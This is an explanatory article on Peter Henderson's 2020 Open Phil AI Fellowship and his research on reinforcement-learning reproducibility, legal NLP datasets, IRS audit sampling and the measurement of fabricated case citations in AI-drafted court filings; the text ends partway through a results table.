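# Peter Henderson's 2020 Open Phil AI Fellowship and his work on machine learning, law and policy

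## The 2020 fellowship and Henderson's career

Peter Henderson is an assistant professor at Princeton University who works on machine learning and related law and policy. In May 2020, while he was a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University, he won an Open Phil AI Fellowship, a grant for PhD students in artificial intelligence that went to ten people that year. The money came through Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Henderson's research, nearly all of it joint work, deals with whether others can reproduce published machine learning results, how machine learning is used in courts and government agencies, and what rules should govern AI models.

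### What the award paid for

Open Philanthropy chose the ten fellows in the 2020 class from more than 380 applicants. It estimated that the class would cost about $2.3 million over five years, an average of about $230,000 per fellow. The actual cost could change with future tuition and with exchange rates, since the class included students at Oxford and Toronto. Open Philanthropy gave only the total for the class, so Henderson's share is unknown.

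Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a funding guide's entry for an October 2019 deadline (which fits a class named the following May), lists a stipend of $40,000 a year, another $10,000 a year in research support, and payment of tuition and fees, all through the fifth year of the PhD. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) lists the same sums a year later. Payments ended after the fifth year, so a student who won the award two years into a PhD could expect three years of funding. This probably explains why the class average was below $250,000, the total for five full years of stipend and research support before tuition.

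Henderson finished at Stanford in 2023. If the fellowship paid him the standard amounts for three years, he received $150,000 plus tuition and fees. This estimate is based on the advertised terms, and no record of the actual payments is public.

### Why the fellows could choose their own topics

Open Philanthropy made the grant as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. It thought that progress in AI might eventually change civilization as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, most likely for the better but with significant risks. One of those risks concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as its developers or users intend. Open Philanthropy asked for alignment methods that would make even highly capable systems "robustly try to do what their designers intended".

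Open Philanthropy gave fellows what it called a "broad mandate" to think through which kinds of research were likely to be most valuable, and then to act on their conclusions. Students interested in any topic within AI could apply, and fellows were not required to work on alignment.

The 2020 fellows had a wide range of interests. Dan Hendrycks, at Berkeley, was trying to identify the components of safe AI and to build tests of how well a model's behavior matches human values. Ethan Perez, at New York University, studied how a system might learn to answer questions that people cannot answer themselves. Cody Coleman, at Stanford, worked instead on making advanced models cheaper to produce. Stanislav Fort, also at Stanford, had interests that included X-ray astrophysics and quantum computing.

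Open Philanthropy did not explain the breadth when it announced the class. Its reasoning is clearer from a grant it had made three years earlier to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA), a large academic laboratory. Open Philanthropy (2017) wanted that grant to support more technical research on AI safety and to increase the number of people who know both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI well. It also argued that keeping research options flexible was valuable in a field as new as AI safety. The fellowship appears to apply the second aim. Open Philanthropy selected fellows for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of their research. It also planned to bring them together once or twice a year, hoping to build a community with a culture of trust and debate.

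Open Philanthropy was therefore investing in people, which makes the results hard to judge. A strong student who later does useful safety work might have done it anyway on a different scholarship, and one who goes in another direction has not broken any condition of the grant. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published an evaluation of the programme that addresses either problem.

Henderson was unusual even among these fellows. Open Philanthropy said his research aimed to create robust decision-making systems grounded in causal inference (methods for telling what causes an outcome from what merely accompanies it), particularly where the data is human language. It said he also studied reproducible and thorough ways of evaluating such systems, so that they "perform as expected when deployed", and worked on the use of machine learning in governance and law. The description covers reliability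 but doesn't mention alignment, though a funder worried about AI systems that fail to do what their designers intended had an obvious reason to care about reliability.

### The other classes, and the end of the programme

Open Philanthropy named five classes of fellows, from 2018 to 2022. The figures below come from its accounts of the 2019 to 2022 classes and from accounts of the 2018 and 2021 classes by Good Ventures, the foundation that has supplied much of the money for Open Philanthropy's grants. The averages are calculated from these figures.

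| Class | Fellows | Estimated total | Average per fellow | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,135,000 | about $162,000 | more than 180 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | about $291,000 | more than 175 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 | more than 380 |
| 2021 | 5 | $1,000,000 or $1,300,000 | $200,000 or $260,000 | 397 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | about $167,000 | not published |

Competition for the fellowship roughly doubled the year Henderson applied. About one in 22 applicants succeeded in 2019, one in 38 in 2020, and one in 79 in 2021.

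The two organisations report different totals for 2021. Open Philanthropy reports $1,000,000 for "four promising machine learning researchers" but introduces five by name, while Good Ventures reports $1,300,000 for five. Most likely, a fifth fellow joined late and Open Philanthropy never corrected its total, though neither organisation has said so. The average for 2022 is low because five of the eleven fellows also held awards from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on risks from AI, which split the cost of those five equally with Open Philanthropy.

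In October 2021, Asya Bergal advertised what seems to have been the fellowship's last round (*Open Phil AI Fellowship*). The yearly sums had not changed since 2019, but she now offered up to five years of support with the possibility of renewal, and she invited students who already had funding to apply for the sake of the community. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* listing has no class after 2022, and the funder has given no public reason for stopping. It continued to fund research in the field in other ways, including a 2025 call for proposals in technical AI safety (Open Philanthropy, *Request for Proposals*), which it did not present as a successor to the fellowship.

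### From McGill to Princeton

Henderson earned his bachelor's degree in engineering and his master's at McGill University in Montreal. He also worked at Amazon, as a software engineer at Amazon Web Services, its cloud computing business, and as an applied scientist on the voice assistant Alexa. According to Rouse, who wrote Princeton's announcement of Henderson's appointment, he worked at Amazon before his master's degree. Henderson's master's thesis, which Joelle Pineau and David Meger supervised, was about reproducibility in deep reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward; it is "deep" when a neural network with several layers chooses the actions.

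His doctoral adviser at Stanford was Dan Jurafsky, who specialises in how computers process human language. "When I started my Ph.D., I was really focused on core machine learning," Henderson told Rouse. He added a law degree because of a longstanding interest in civil and human rights. As a law student he co-led a project that gave free legal help to victims of domestic violence, and he represented people serving long prison sentences for minor crimes. According to *Peter Henderson*, a short Copyright Society biography from about 2023, he spent time at the California Supreme Court with Justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. He also advised the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation, on machine learning and the command and control of US nuclear weapons.

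During these years Henderson was a graduate fellow at Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab). He and his team spent time with Internal Revenue Service staff to study how the agency uses machine learning in tax audits. To explain why he prefers to work from inside an agency, he gave Rouse the example of the Dutch tax authority, which had relied on an algorithm that wrongly marked thousands of innocent people as fraudsters. A human was supposed to check each decision, he said, but "instead, they were rubber stamping it". The mistake then spread because other parts of the government could see that someone had been flagged. Evaluating only the algorithm's accuracy would miss both the lack of human review and the spread of the error.

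Henderson was also lead author of "Foundation Models and Fair Use" (2023), a paper on copyright. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Many are language models, which learn to predict and produce text from large amounts of existing text, much of it under copyright. Arvind Narayanan, who directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, cited Henderson's expertise on these copyright questions when he welcomed the appointment.

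Stanford awarded both degrees in 2023, according to Princeton University's *Peter Henderson* entry, and Henderson started at Princeton in January 2024. He holds a joint appointment in the computer science department and the School of Public and International Affairs, belongs to Narayanan's center, and runs the POLARIS Lab, a research group. In autumn 2024 he taught *Artificial Intelligence, Law, & Public Policy*, which required no technical background. The weekly topics included copyright, liability for harm, free speech, discrimination and antitrust. Students had to consider whether training a model on copyrighted work should count as fair use. They also had to consider the Dutch problem of how to make sure that a human "in the loop" is actually doing the job.

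He was still in the post in the second half of 2026. Princeton Engineering's *Peter Henderson* profile lists the same two appointments, as does the *Peter Henderson* page at Stanford RegLab, where he is now a faculty affiliate. Stanford University's *Peter Henderson* directory page, however, gives the title "Visiting Professor, Stanford Law School" above a biography from his student days. He could hold a visiting post alongside the Princeton job, but a separate Stanford Law School conference biography mentions only Princeton, so the title is best treated as unconfirmed.

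Henderson's description of his field has changed since 2020. He now also mentors trainees at MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with established ones to work on AI safety, and his MATS profile sums up his work as "reinforcement learning, alignment, and law". The projects he offers there include using tools from law to write better rules for AI agents, and testing whether an agent that explores on its own over long periods stays aligned. These projects are much closer to Open Philanthropy's stated concern than anything in the 2020 description. The whole field turned towards language models and their safety over the same six years, so it would be rash to credit the fellowship with the change.

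### Which work the money supported

The fellowship funded Henderson's doctoral study and did not commission particular papers. It is therefore fair to assume that the award helped to support him during the research he did between 2020 and 2023. This does not establish that any given paper depended on the award, that Open Philanthropy chose the subject, or who paid his co-authors. An acknowledgement of the fellowship in a paper would confirm only that it supported him. Research that he began at Princeton falls outside the grant because he had his doctorate by then.

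Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) also thanked the "Open Philanthropy Project" in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, along with two Canadian research funders and an Amazon programme that gives researchers computing credits. The paper came out of McGill almost three years before the fellowship, so they cannot have been thanking Open Philanthropy for the fellowship.

The funding probably came from Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MILA, which was worth $2.4 million over four years. Most of that went to Yoshua Bengio and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal, but $800,000, or $200,000 a year, was for two McGill professors, Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup. Both are co-authors of the 2017 paper, and Pineau was one of Henderson's two supervisors. The dates also fit, since Good Ventures' *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* entry puts the award in May 2017. The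 paper's acknowledgement names the funder but no particular grant, so the link is an inference, though a fairly safe one. If it is right, Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for Henderson's research on reproducibility through his supervisor's grant when he was a master's student, well before it awarded him the fellowship.

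## Testing whether reinforcement learning results can be reproduced

Henderson's work on reproducibility began at McGill with "Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters", which appeared as a preprint in 2017 and at a conference in 2018. In it, Henderson and colleagues measured how much a reported score depends on details that researchers often leave out of their papers. Researchers usually test a new reinforcement learning algorithm by comparing its average score with those of older algorithms on the same simulated tasks. If the scores also change for reasons unrelated to the algorithms, the new one can look better when it isn't.

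### How the experiments worked

The team tested the algorithms TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR. Each repeatedly adjusts the policy, the neural network that chooses actions, in the direction that should raise the total reward. The tasks involved simulated robots. Hopper has one leg, HalfCheetah and Walker2d have two, and Swimmer is a jointed chain in a fluid.

The researchers varied the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the size of the network), the codebase (the particular program that implements an algorithm) and the random seed (the number that starts a computer's random number generator). They usually trained each configuration five times with different seeds, and changed one factor at a time.

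A seed can matter a great deal because a reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data. Two agents that differ slightly at the start collect different experience, which makes them differ more. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identified the sources of randomness: the network's starting weights, the agent's exploratory actions, the choice of past experience to learn from, sometimes the environment, and small numerical differences on the graphics processor. When they controlled all of these sources, repeated runs were identical. When they let just one vary, the scores could change substantially. Fixing the seed therefore lets someone else repeat a run exactly, but it doesn't show whether a different seed would give a similar result.

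### What changed the scores

PPO averaged 2,790 on Hopper when its policy network had two layers of 64 units, and 61 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. By the team's measure, the larger network's updates changed the policy about 34 times as much, so anyone using it would probably have to retune PPO's limits on each update. The score of 61 comes from changing only the network and is not the best PPO could do with it.

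Results also varied with the codebase. TRPO averaged 1,939 on HalfCheetah with the original code, 834 with the research library rllab, and 205 with OpenAI's Baselines library. The comparison was imperfect because the rllab version used a simple linear function where the others used a second neural network. Elsewhere in the paper, Henderson and colleagues reported averages of 1,046 and 1,255 for the Baselines version on the same task, and did not reconcile them with the 205.

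The ranking of the algorithms depended on the task. These are the average scores from the main comparison by Henderson and colleagues, with five runs behind each:

| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 3,889 | 1,255 | 3,043 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,547 | 2,965 | 2,716 |
| Walker2d | 1,582 | 2,285 | 3,073 | 2,927 |
| Swimmer | 32 | 50 | 215 | 108 |

DDPG came first on HalfCheetah and last on everything else, so a paper that showed only HalfCheetah would make it look like the best algorithm. On Swimmer, an agent could score about 130 by curling up and flailing without learning to swim, and three of the four algorithms averaged less than that. The team recommended showing videos of the trained agent alongside its scores, because scores can rise when the agent is only getting better at flailing.

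### A 44% lead that could be noise

On Walker2d, ACKTR's average score of 2,285 was 44% higher than DDPG's 1,582. To see how reliable this lead was, Henderson and colleagues used the bootstrap, a method that treats the observed scores as representative of all the scores an algorithm might produce. They drew five scores at random from each algorithm's five, allowing repeats, and calculated the percentage difference. Doing this 10,000 times gave a 95% confidence interval from −81% to 112%. The data were therefore compatible with ACKTR scoring far lower than DDPG or more than twice as high.

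A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread of the runs, led to the same conclusion. It gave p = 0.334, meaning that if the algorithms were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about a third of the time.

The interval is unreliable, however. When the comparison is reversed, DDPG trailed ACKTR by 31%, with an interval from −91% to 1%. The same ten scores now look almost conclusive, although they looked far from conclusive in the original comparison. This happens because the team's version of the bootstrap flips the range of resampled results around the observed difference, and a percentage gain differs in size from the corresponding percentage loss. The conclusion of "no clear difference" still holds, but the exact endpoints deserve little weight.

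### Ten runs of the same algorithm

In the paper's best-known experiment, the team trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two curves differed significantly (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016), even though both groups used the same algorithm and settings.

Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and even a sound test at the usual threshold of p = 0.05 should find a "significant" difference in about six of them. Henderson and colleagues said they divided the runs at random, but they showed only one split and did not report results for the other 125. Their p-value is also an average over the whole training curve, so it is not the probability of drawing such a split. Even the split with the largest gap in final score would have a 1 in 126 chance of being drawn, or about 0.008. The experiment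 shows that seeds alone can produce a convincing false difference, but not how often they do.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often runs of the same algorithm appear to differ significantly. They began with a similar case, in which two sets of five DDPG runs differed "significantly" (p = 0.031) even though the code was identical. Then they took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups, and counted the false alarms. With five runs in each group, the bootstrap test gave a false alarm about 10% of the time. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, did so only slightly more often than the intended 5%. This suggests that the difference in the 2017 split was unusual.

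Missing a real difference is the more serious danger with five runs. An experiment's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) found by simulation that with five runs per algorithm, Welch's test detects a difference of one standard deviation only about 27% of the time. Reaching 80% takes about 20 runs per algorithm, or up to 100 if the difference is half that size. They also trained two newer algorithms 192 times each on HalfCheetah. The difference between them was large, at 0.93 standard deviations, but detecting it reliably still required 10 to 15 runs.

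Colas and colleagues rejected the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which was used in 2017. It checks whether two sets of scores differ in any way, so it cannot establish which algorithm is better. They also advised against bootstrap tests with fewer than 50 runs, but the 2017 intervals were based on five.

The practical advice from Henderson and colleagues has aged better than their statistics. They wanted researchers to:

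- report every hyperparameter, implementation detail and evaluation method, and publish the code
- check that an older algorithm reaches its originally published score before claiming to beat it
- run many seeds and test whether the difference is significant
- show results on a range of tasks, including unfavourable ones.

They did not say how many seeds count as "many". One paper they reviewed reported only its best two or three runs, and another only its best five. Reporting only the best runs would be more misleading if more seeds were run.

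### Tests too small to detect progress

At Stanford, Henderson also studied statistical power in natural language processing. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) studied comparisons between models that were already trained, so the noise they measured came from the limited number of test questions or human raters. If 65% of all people prefer system B to system A, a survey of 100 people has more than an 80% chance of detecting the preference, but a survey of 25 has only about a 30% chance. When the smaller survey does find a significant difference, it tends to exaggerate the size of that difference, because only an unusually lopsided sample reaches statistical significance.

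The team applied this reasoning to GLUE, a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing systems) for language understanding. One task, MRPC, had 1,725 test items, so a new model would have to beat the best existing one by about 1.6 percentage points for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Papers claiming a new record on MRPC had reported an average gain of 0.6 points. Card and his co-authors estimated that only 46% of the GLUE comparisons they collected had adequate power. They suggested expanding or retiring the smallest test sets.

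Human evaluations had similar problems. In a sample of 41 papers from a 2019 conference, the most common design had three people rate each of 100 items. With typical variation between raters, this design could reliably detect only large differences, around a fifth of the rating scale. Many of the papers left out basic details, and about a third of the experiments did not report how many ratings each item received.

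Card and colleagues thanked the Toyota Research Institute for funding and did not mention Open Philanthropy. Their GLUE analysis used the leaderboard as of 6 May 2020, so the work was probably well under way when Henderson's fellowship began.

### Counting the energy

More runs use more electricity, and in early 2020 almost nobody in machine learning reported how much. For *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints*, Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020) sampled 100 papers from NeurIPS 2019, a leading machine learning conference. Forty-five gave some measure of running time, one measured energy, and none reported carbon emissions. The team submitted the work to a journal in April 2020, so it also started before the award.

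Henderson and his colleagues built a tool that measures the power drawn by a computer's processors and memory during an experiment, adds an allowance for overheads such as cooling, and multiplies the total by the carbon intensity of the local electricity grid. Researchers had often used the number of arithmetic operations to estimate energy use, but across image classifiers of different designs, that number accounted for only about 8% of the variation. Changing where a job ran could reduce emissions far more than reducing the number of operations. The same job would cause about 30 times more emissions in Estonia, which burned oil shale, than in Quebec, which relied on hydroelectric power.

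The team also ranked reinforcement learning algorithms by score and energy use together. They calculated that if each student in a class of 235 trained an agent five times on the video game Pong, using PPO instead of the older algorithm DQN would save 888 kilowatt-hours, about as much electricity as an average US home uses in a month.

Running an experiment with 20 random seeds makes it harder to save energy. Henderson and colleagues recommended test environments that use less energy where these would prove the same point, but they did not ask researchers to run fewer experiments. They also argued for releasing code and trained models, partly because others otherwise have to use the energy again. They hoped that every paper would include a short carbon statement, but uptake seems to have been limited. Castaño (2023), in *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models*, found that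 the share of models reporting emissions had stalled on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models.

### What has changed since

Reinforcement learning papers now commonly show confidence intervals, often for an average over many tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this still hides how much individual runs vary. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, so it shrinks as runs accumulate, while the spread between runs stays the same. They trained PPO and another algorithm, SAC, 100 times on each of 59 tasks. The scores were compatible with a bell curve in only about 32% of cases. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the PPO runs failed, and the usual summary of the average plus or minus one standard deviation did not cover the failures. They propose reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th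 percentile, so that anyone deploying such a system can see how bad an unlucky run might be.

The number of runs remains a problem, now for language models as well. Developers use reinforcement learning to refine these models after their initial training, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the standard power calculation to that stage. Each method needs roughly 16 × (σ/Δ)² runs to detect a true difference Δ with 80% power, where σ is the standard deviation across runs. With a measured σ of 5 percentage points, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs and a gain of 2 points takes about 99, but "almost nobody runs a hundred seeds." By the same formula, detecting ACKTR's lead over DDPG on Walker2d would have taken nearly 40 runs of each, if the true gap was as large as the observed one.

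Pablo Samuel Castro, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that measuring algorithms' performance more carefully would fix the underlying problem. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), he compared DQN with Rainbow, a later algorithm that builds on it, and found that the ranking could change dramatically with the choice of Atari games. Two standard software libraries end an episode by default when the player loses a life, while two others continue until the game is over, and this difference can change the scores a lot. Extra seeds would make a ranking on one set of games more certain, but would not show whether it holds for another set or for a real-world problem.

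Castro wants researchers to focus less on beating scores and more on finding out why an algorithm behaves as it does, and he thinks old benchmarks are still useful for that. He used five runs per game himself, so some of the reversals he found could be noise. More runs would not remove the mismatch between the libraries, though, because it comes from their default settings.

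## Machine learning for legal texts, tax audits and court filings

A benchmark can also fail to show progress because it is too easy, and this seems to have happened in law. Several studies had found that models trained on court decisions did little or no better on legal tasks than models trained on books and Wikipedia, even though lawyers regard legal language as distinct. In *When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021), Zheng, Guha and colleagues at Stanford, including Henderson, suspected that the tasks were the reason and built a harder test called CaseHOLD.

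CaseHOLD has 53,137 multiple-choice questions about holdings. A holding is the legal rule that a court applies to the facts of a case, and later litigants can rely on it. When judges cite a case, they often add a note in brackets that begins with "holding that". To make each question, the team removed the note and offered five choices, the original and four similarly worded holdings from other cases. A law student answered 94% of the questions in a pilot version correctly.

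The researchers then trained BERT, a language model from Google, on about 3.4 million US court decisions. They compared the result with a version trained for just as long on general text, so extra training alone could not explain a difference. On CaseHOLD, the legal model scored 69.5 and the general one 62.3 on F1, a measure that combines how many of a model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. The gain was only 1.6 points on recognising sentences that overrule an earlier case, where the general model already scored 95.8. It was 1.4 points on spotting unfair terms in consumer contracts, which have less in common with court decisions. Legal training helped most when the model had few worked examples of the task, which is common in law because lawyers' time is expensive.

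The advantage of legal training has since narrowed, apparently because general training now provides much of the same benefit. *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (Stammbach, 2026), which Henderson co-wrote, started from a newer model that had already trained on about 500 times as much text as BERT. Further training on 8.3 million court opinions raised its CaseHOLD score from 74.8 to 76.1. Training a model from scratch on legal text, the best approach in 2021, gave 74.9.

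### What courts can teach about filtering data

Training a legal model requires a lot of legal text. In *Pile of Law*, Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) released about 256 gigabytes of it in English from 35 sources, including court opinions and filings, contracts, statutes, regulations, legislative records and government agency decisions. All of it was already public, but nobody had gathered it for research on this scale. Henderson acknowledged the Open Phil fellowship's support in both this paper and the tax audit paper of the same year.

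The team also asked what developers should leave out of training data. It reviewed five major training efforts, including the one behind GPT-3, and found that none explicitly filtered out sensitive personal information. Filtering of offensive material ranged from a list of banned words to none. Courts have dealt with a similar problem for much longer, because they publish documents that contain private facts and offensive language.

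Nearly every legal system the team compared protects the identities of minors, and none normally publishes bank account numbers, dates of birth or identity numbers. A developer could apply these rules to any dataset. US federal courts keep a date of birth out of public filings even when it is available elsewhere, which suggests that developers shouldn't train on something just because it is on the open web.

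Other rules differ between countries, reflecting different values. Courts in the US, Canada and China name the parties in ordinary civil cases, while German courts do not. Germany seals almost all criminal records after a set time, but US federal courts almost never seal them. Henderson and his co-authors suggested treating the US rules, which lean furthest towards openness, as a minimum.

Courts distinguish between using a slur and quoting one. A judge in a discrimination case may need to quote exactly what a supervisor said, and filtering with a list of banned words would remove the ruling along with the abuse. However, many models at the time read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so a long quotation could fill the whole passage and the model would learn from it as if it were direct speech.

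### What the filtering experiments found

Judges make many decisions about anonymity case by case, so the team tested whether a model could learn the pattern from the documents. US immigration appeal decisions sometimes name the applicant and sometimes use initials. A small model learned to predict which, with an F1 score of about 80. When the researchers added a sentence mentioning asylum or torture to unrelated biographies, the model became more likely to recommend hiding the name. Mentioning a crime made it less likely. This matches federal regulations, which protect asylum information but allow disclosure in connection with criminal proceedings. However, the words most strongly linked to anonymity included some general legal vocabulary, so the model had probably picked up some irrelevant cues.

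Existing filters for offensive language did badly on Supreme Court opinions. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the court quoted a ban on interracial marriage in order to strike it down. Four filters scored the quotation between 0.52 and 0.94, where 1 means certainly toxic. All four gave lower scores, between 0.26 and 0.54, to a passage from *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) that denied citizenship to the descendants of enslaved Africans. A developer who deleted documents above a fixed score could therefore lose a landmark civil rights decision and keep a notoriously racist one. Scores also varied with the length of the passage. On one filter, adding two sentences on either side of a toxic sentence lowered its score by about 56 percentage points.

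These results are good evidence against crude filters, but they do not settle what a better filter should do. Choosing between German and American privacy rules requires a judgment about values, which more data cannot provide. A model that learns from judges will also learn their inconsistencies, and Henderson and colleagues acknowledged inconsistencies in the rules on sealing cases. Professional rules restrain lawyers from using slurs but do much less about stereotypes, and the team could not measure how common stereotypes were in the collection. Courts also wrote their rules so that the public could inspect legal proceedings, a purpose that may not justify including a person's name in a model that can repeat it in any context.

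### Choosing which tax returns to audit

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) conducts operational audits to recover unpaid tax, choosing returns that look wrong. It also conducts research audits to measure how much tax goes unpaid across the country, choosing about 15,000 returns a year at random within groups based on income and tax credits. The IRS uses the research results to help estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. The estimate was $441 billion when Henderson's team was writing.

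The IRS uses audits both to collect unpaid tax and to estimate how honestly taxpayers as a whole report what they owe, and these aims conflict. Auditing only suspicious returns would make taxpayers look much less honest than they are, while auditing only at random would collect less money and put many people through an audit who had done nothing wrong. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tried to serve both aims with a single set of audits. Three of the eight authors listed the IRS as their affiliation, and the agency gave the team access to masked audit records.

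Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

1. A model uses 500 pieces of information about each return to predict how much extra tax an audit would find.
2. A formula turns the predictions into scores. One adjustable setting controls how strongly the scores favour returns with high predictions.
3. The method sorts the returns into groups with similar scores.
4. It picks a group at random, with better odds for groups with higher scores, and then picks a return at random from that group. It repeats this until it has used up the audit budget.

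The resulting sample overrepresents suspicious returns, but the agency can correct for this because it knows each return's chance of selection. With the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard survey method, an audit that finds r dollars on a return whose chance of selection was p adds r/p to the estimated national total.

If an audit finds $5,000 on a return that had a 0.02 chance of selection, it counts as $5,000 ÷ 0.02 = $250,000, because the return represents about 50 like it. If the agency repeated the draw many times, this return would add $250,000 in 2% of the draws and nothing in the rest, for an average of $5,000, which is exactly what it should contribute. The same holds for every return with some chance of selection, so the total is right on average even if the model's predictions are poor. However, an unexpectedly large finding on a return that was unlikely to be selected can change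 the estimate a lot. The team added an option to give each group a minimum chance of selection, which limits this effect.

### How the method compared

The team tested the method on research audits from 2006 to 2014, for which the IRS already had the results. In each simulated year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000. It received the results a year late, as the IRS usually does, so it chose at random for the first two years. The researchers repeated the simulation 20 times on different subsets of the data.

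The main alternatives were to audit the returns with the highest predictions ("greedy"), to do the same but choose some returns at random ("mostly greedy"), and to give extra priority to returns with uncertain predictions. All three used the model's predictions to estimate the population average. The table shows the settings that earned the most. Bias is the average error in that estimate, and spread is its standard deviation between runs.

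| Method | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Priority to uncertain returns | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Mostly greedy | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, setting 1 | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, setting 2 | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

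All the methods except random selection found similar amounts of tax, with overlapping margins of error. Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much as random selection and almost eliminated the bias, but its individual estimates were often far off. The mostly greedy method produced the most accurate estimates on this test. Its typical error (the root mean square, which combines bias and spread) was about 10%, compared with 15% for random selection, 19% for greedy and 25% for the steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling.

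The argument for the new method therefore depends on how much an agency values a guarantee that its estimates are unbiased. Henderson and colleagues considered estimates without one "unacceptable for many public sector uses". That is reasonable, because the spread of the estimates shrinks as the number of audits grows, and the IRS does far more than 600 a year, but more audits may not remove a bias. In real use, the agency also would not know how large the bias was.

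Methods that found more tax also tended to select people with higher incomes for audit. Giving priority to returns with uncertain predictions shifted audits further toward high earners, because the model's errors were larger for them, but it did not find more money. The team warned that research audits may miss some misreporting by the highest earners, in which case an algorithm trained on those audits would miss it too.

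The method gives an unbiased estimate of what auditors would find, which can be well below what people owe. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the IRS adjusts its figures for evasion that examiners miss. According to GAO, the adjustment raises the estimate of tax lost through individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion, and the IRS had not analysed what causes the undetected part. Henderson's team left this adjustment out of its experiments.

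### Whether the IRS used the research

The 2022 paper reported that the IRS was already incorporating "this and related research" into its audit selection, and Rouse repeated this in Princeton's announcement of Henderson's appointment. Both accounts come from people connected with the research or with Princeton.

GAO's *Tax Gap* reports that the IRS was piloting a new, AI-based way to sample returns more efficiently for its research audits. GAO's explainer *Artificial Intelligence May Help IRS Close Tax Gap* describes AI models that help choose a representative sample and others that identify returns likely to owe more. The Stanford team tried to combine these two aims in the same audit programme. Because IRS staff co-wrote the research, it probably influenced the pilot. GAO's description does not establish that the agency adopted Adaptive Bin Sampling or that the pilot recovered more tax.

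Outsiders will find it hard to learn more. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Sixty-five of the 126 were either too sensitive to report publicly or exempt from public reporting as research and development.

### False citations in court filings

At Princeton, after the fellowship ended, Henderson studied fabricated citations in court filings. Lawyers and people representing themselves now use AI to draft legal documents, and some of the cases it cites do not exist. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) combined their own records with other public datasets and identified more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations.

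To test whether better models would solve the problem, as many people expected, the team gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and looked up the more than 8,000 citations they produced. A citation counted as false if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The share of false citations fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI has since released newer models, so 6.57% may not be the current rate. The newer models in the test also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. The count excluded real cases that a model had misdescribed, so the full error rate was probably higher.

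The team then tested whether AI could find the errors. Its benchmark, LePhantomCite, has 1,300 entries. A thousand are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common, and the team planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are AI-written summaries of holdings, which the researchers checked by hand and found only 42 to be correct.

The models could look up cases in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, and search the web. GPT-5 ran in the team's own software, which kept a record of what the model had verified and allowed up to 30 steps per excerpt. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model from Anthropic, ran in the company's Claude Code software. The table gives recall, the share of planted or confirmed errors that each system found.

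| Type of error | What is wrong | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | No such case exists | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name mismatch | The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Incorrect page reference | The cited page does not support the point | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the case | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | The case does not support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |
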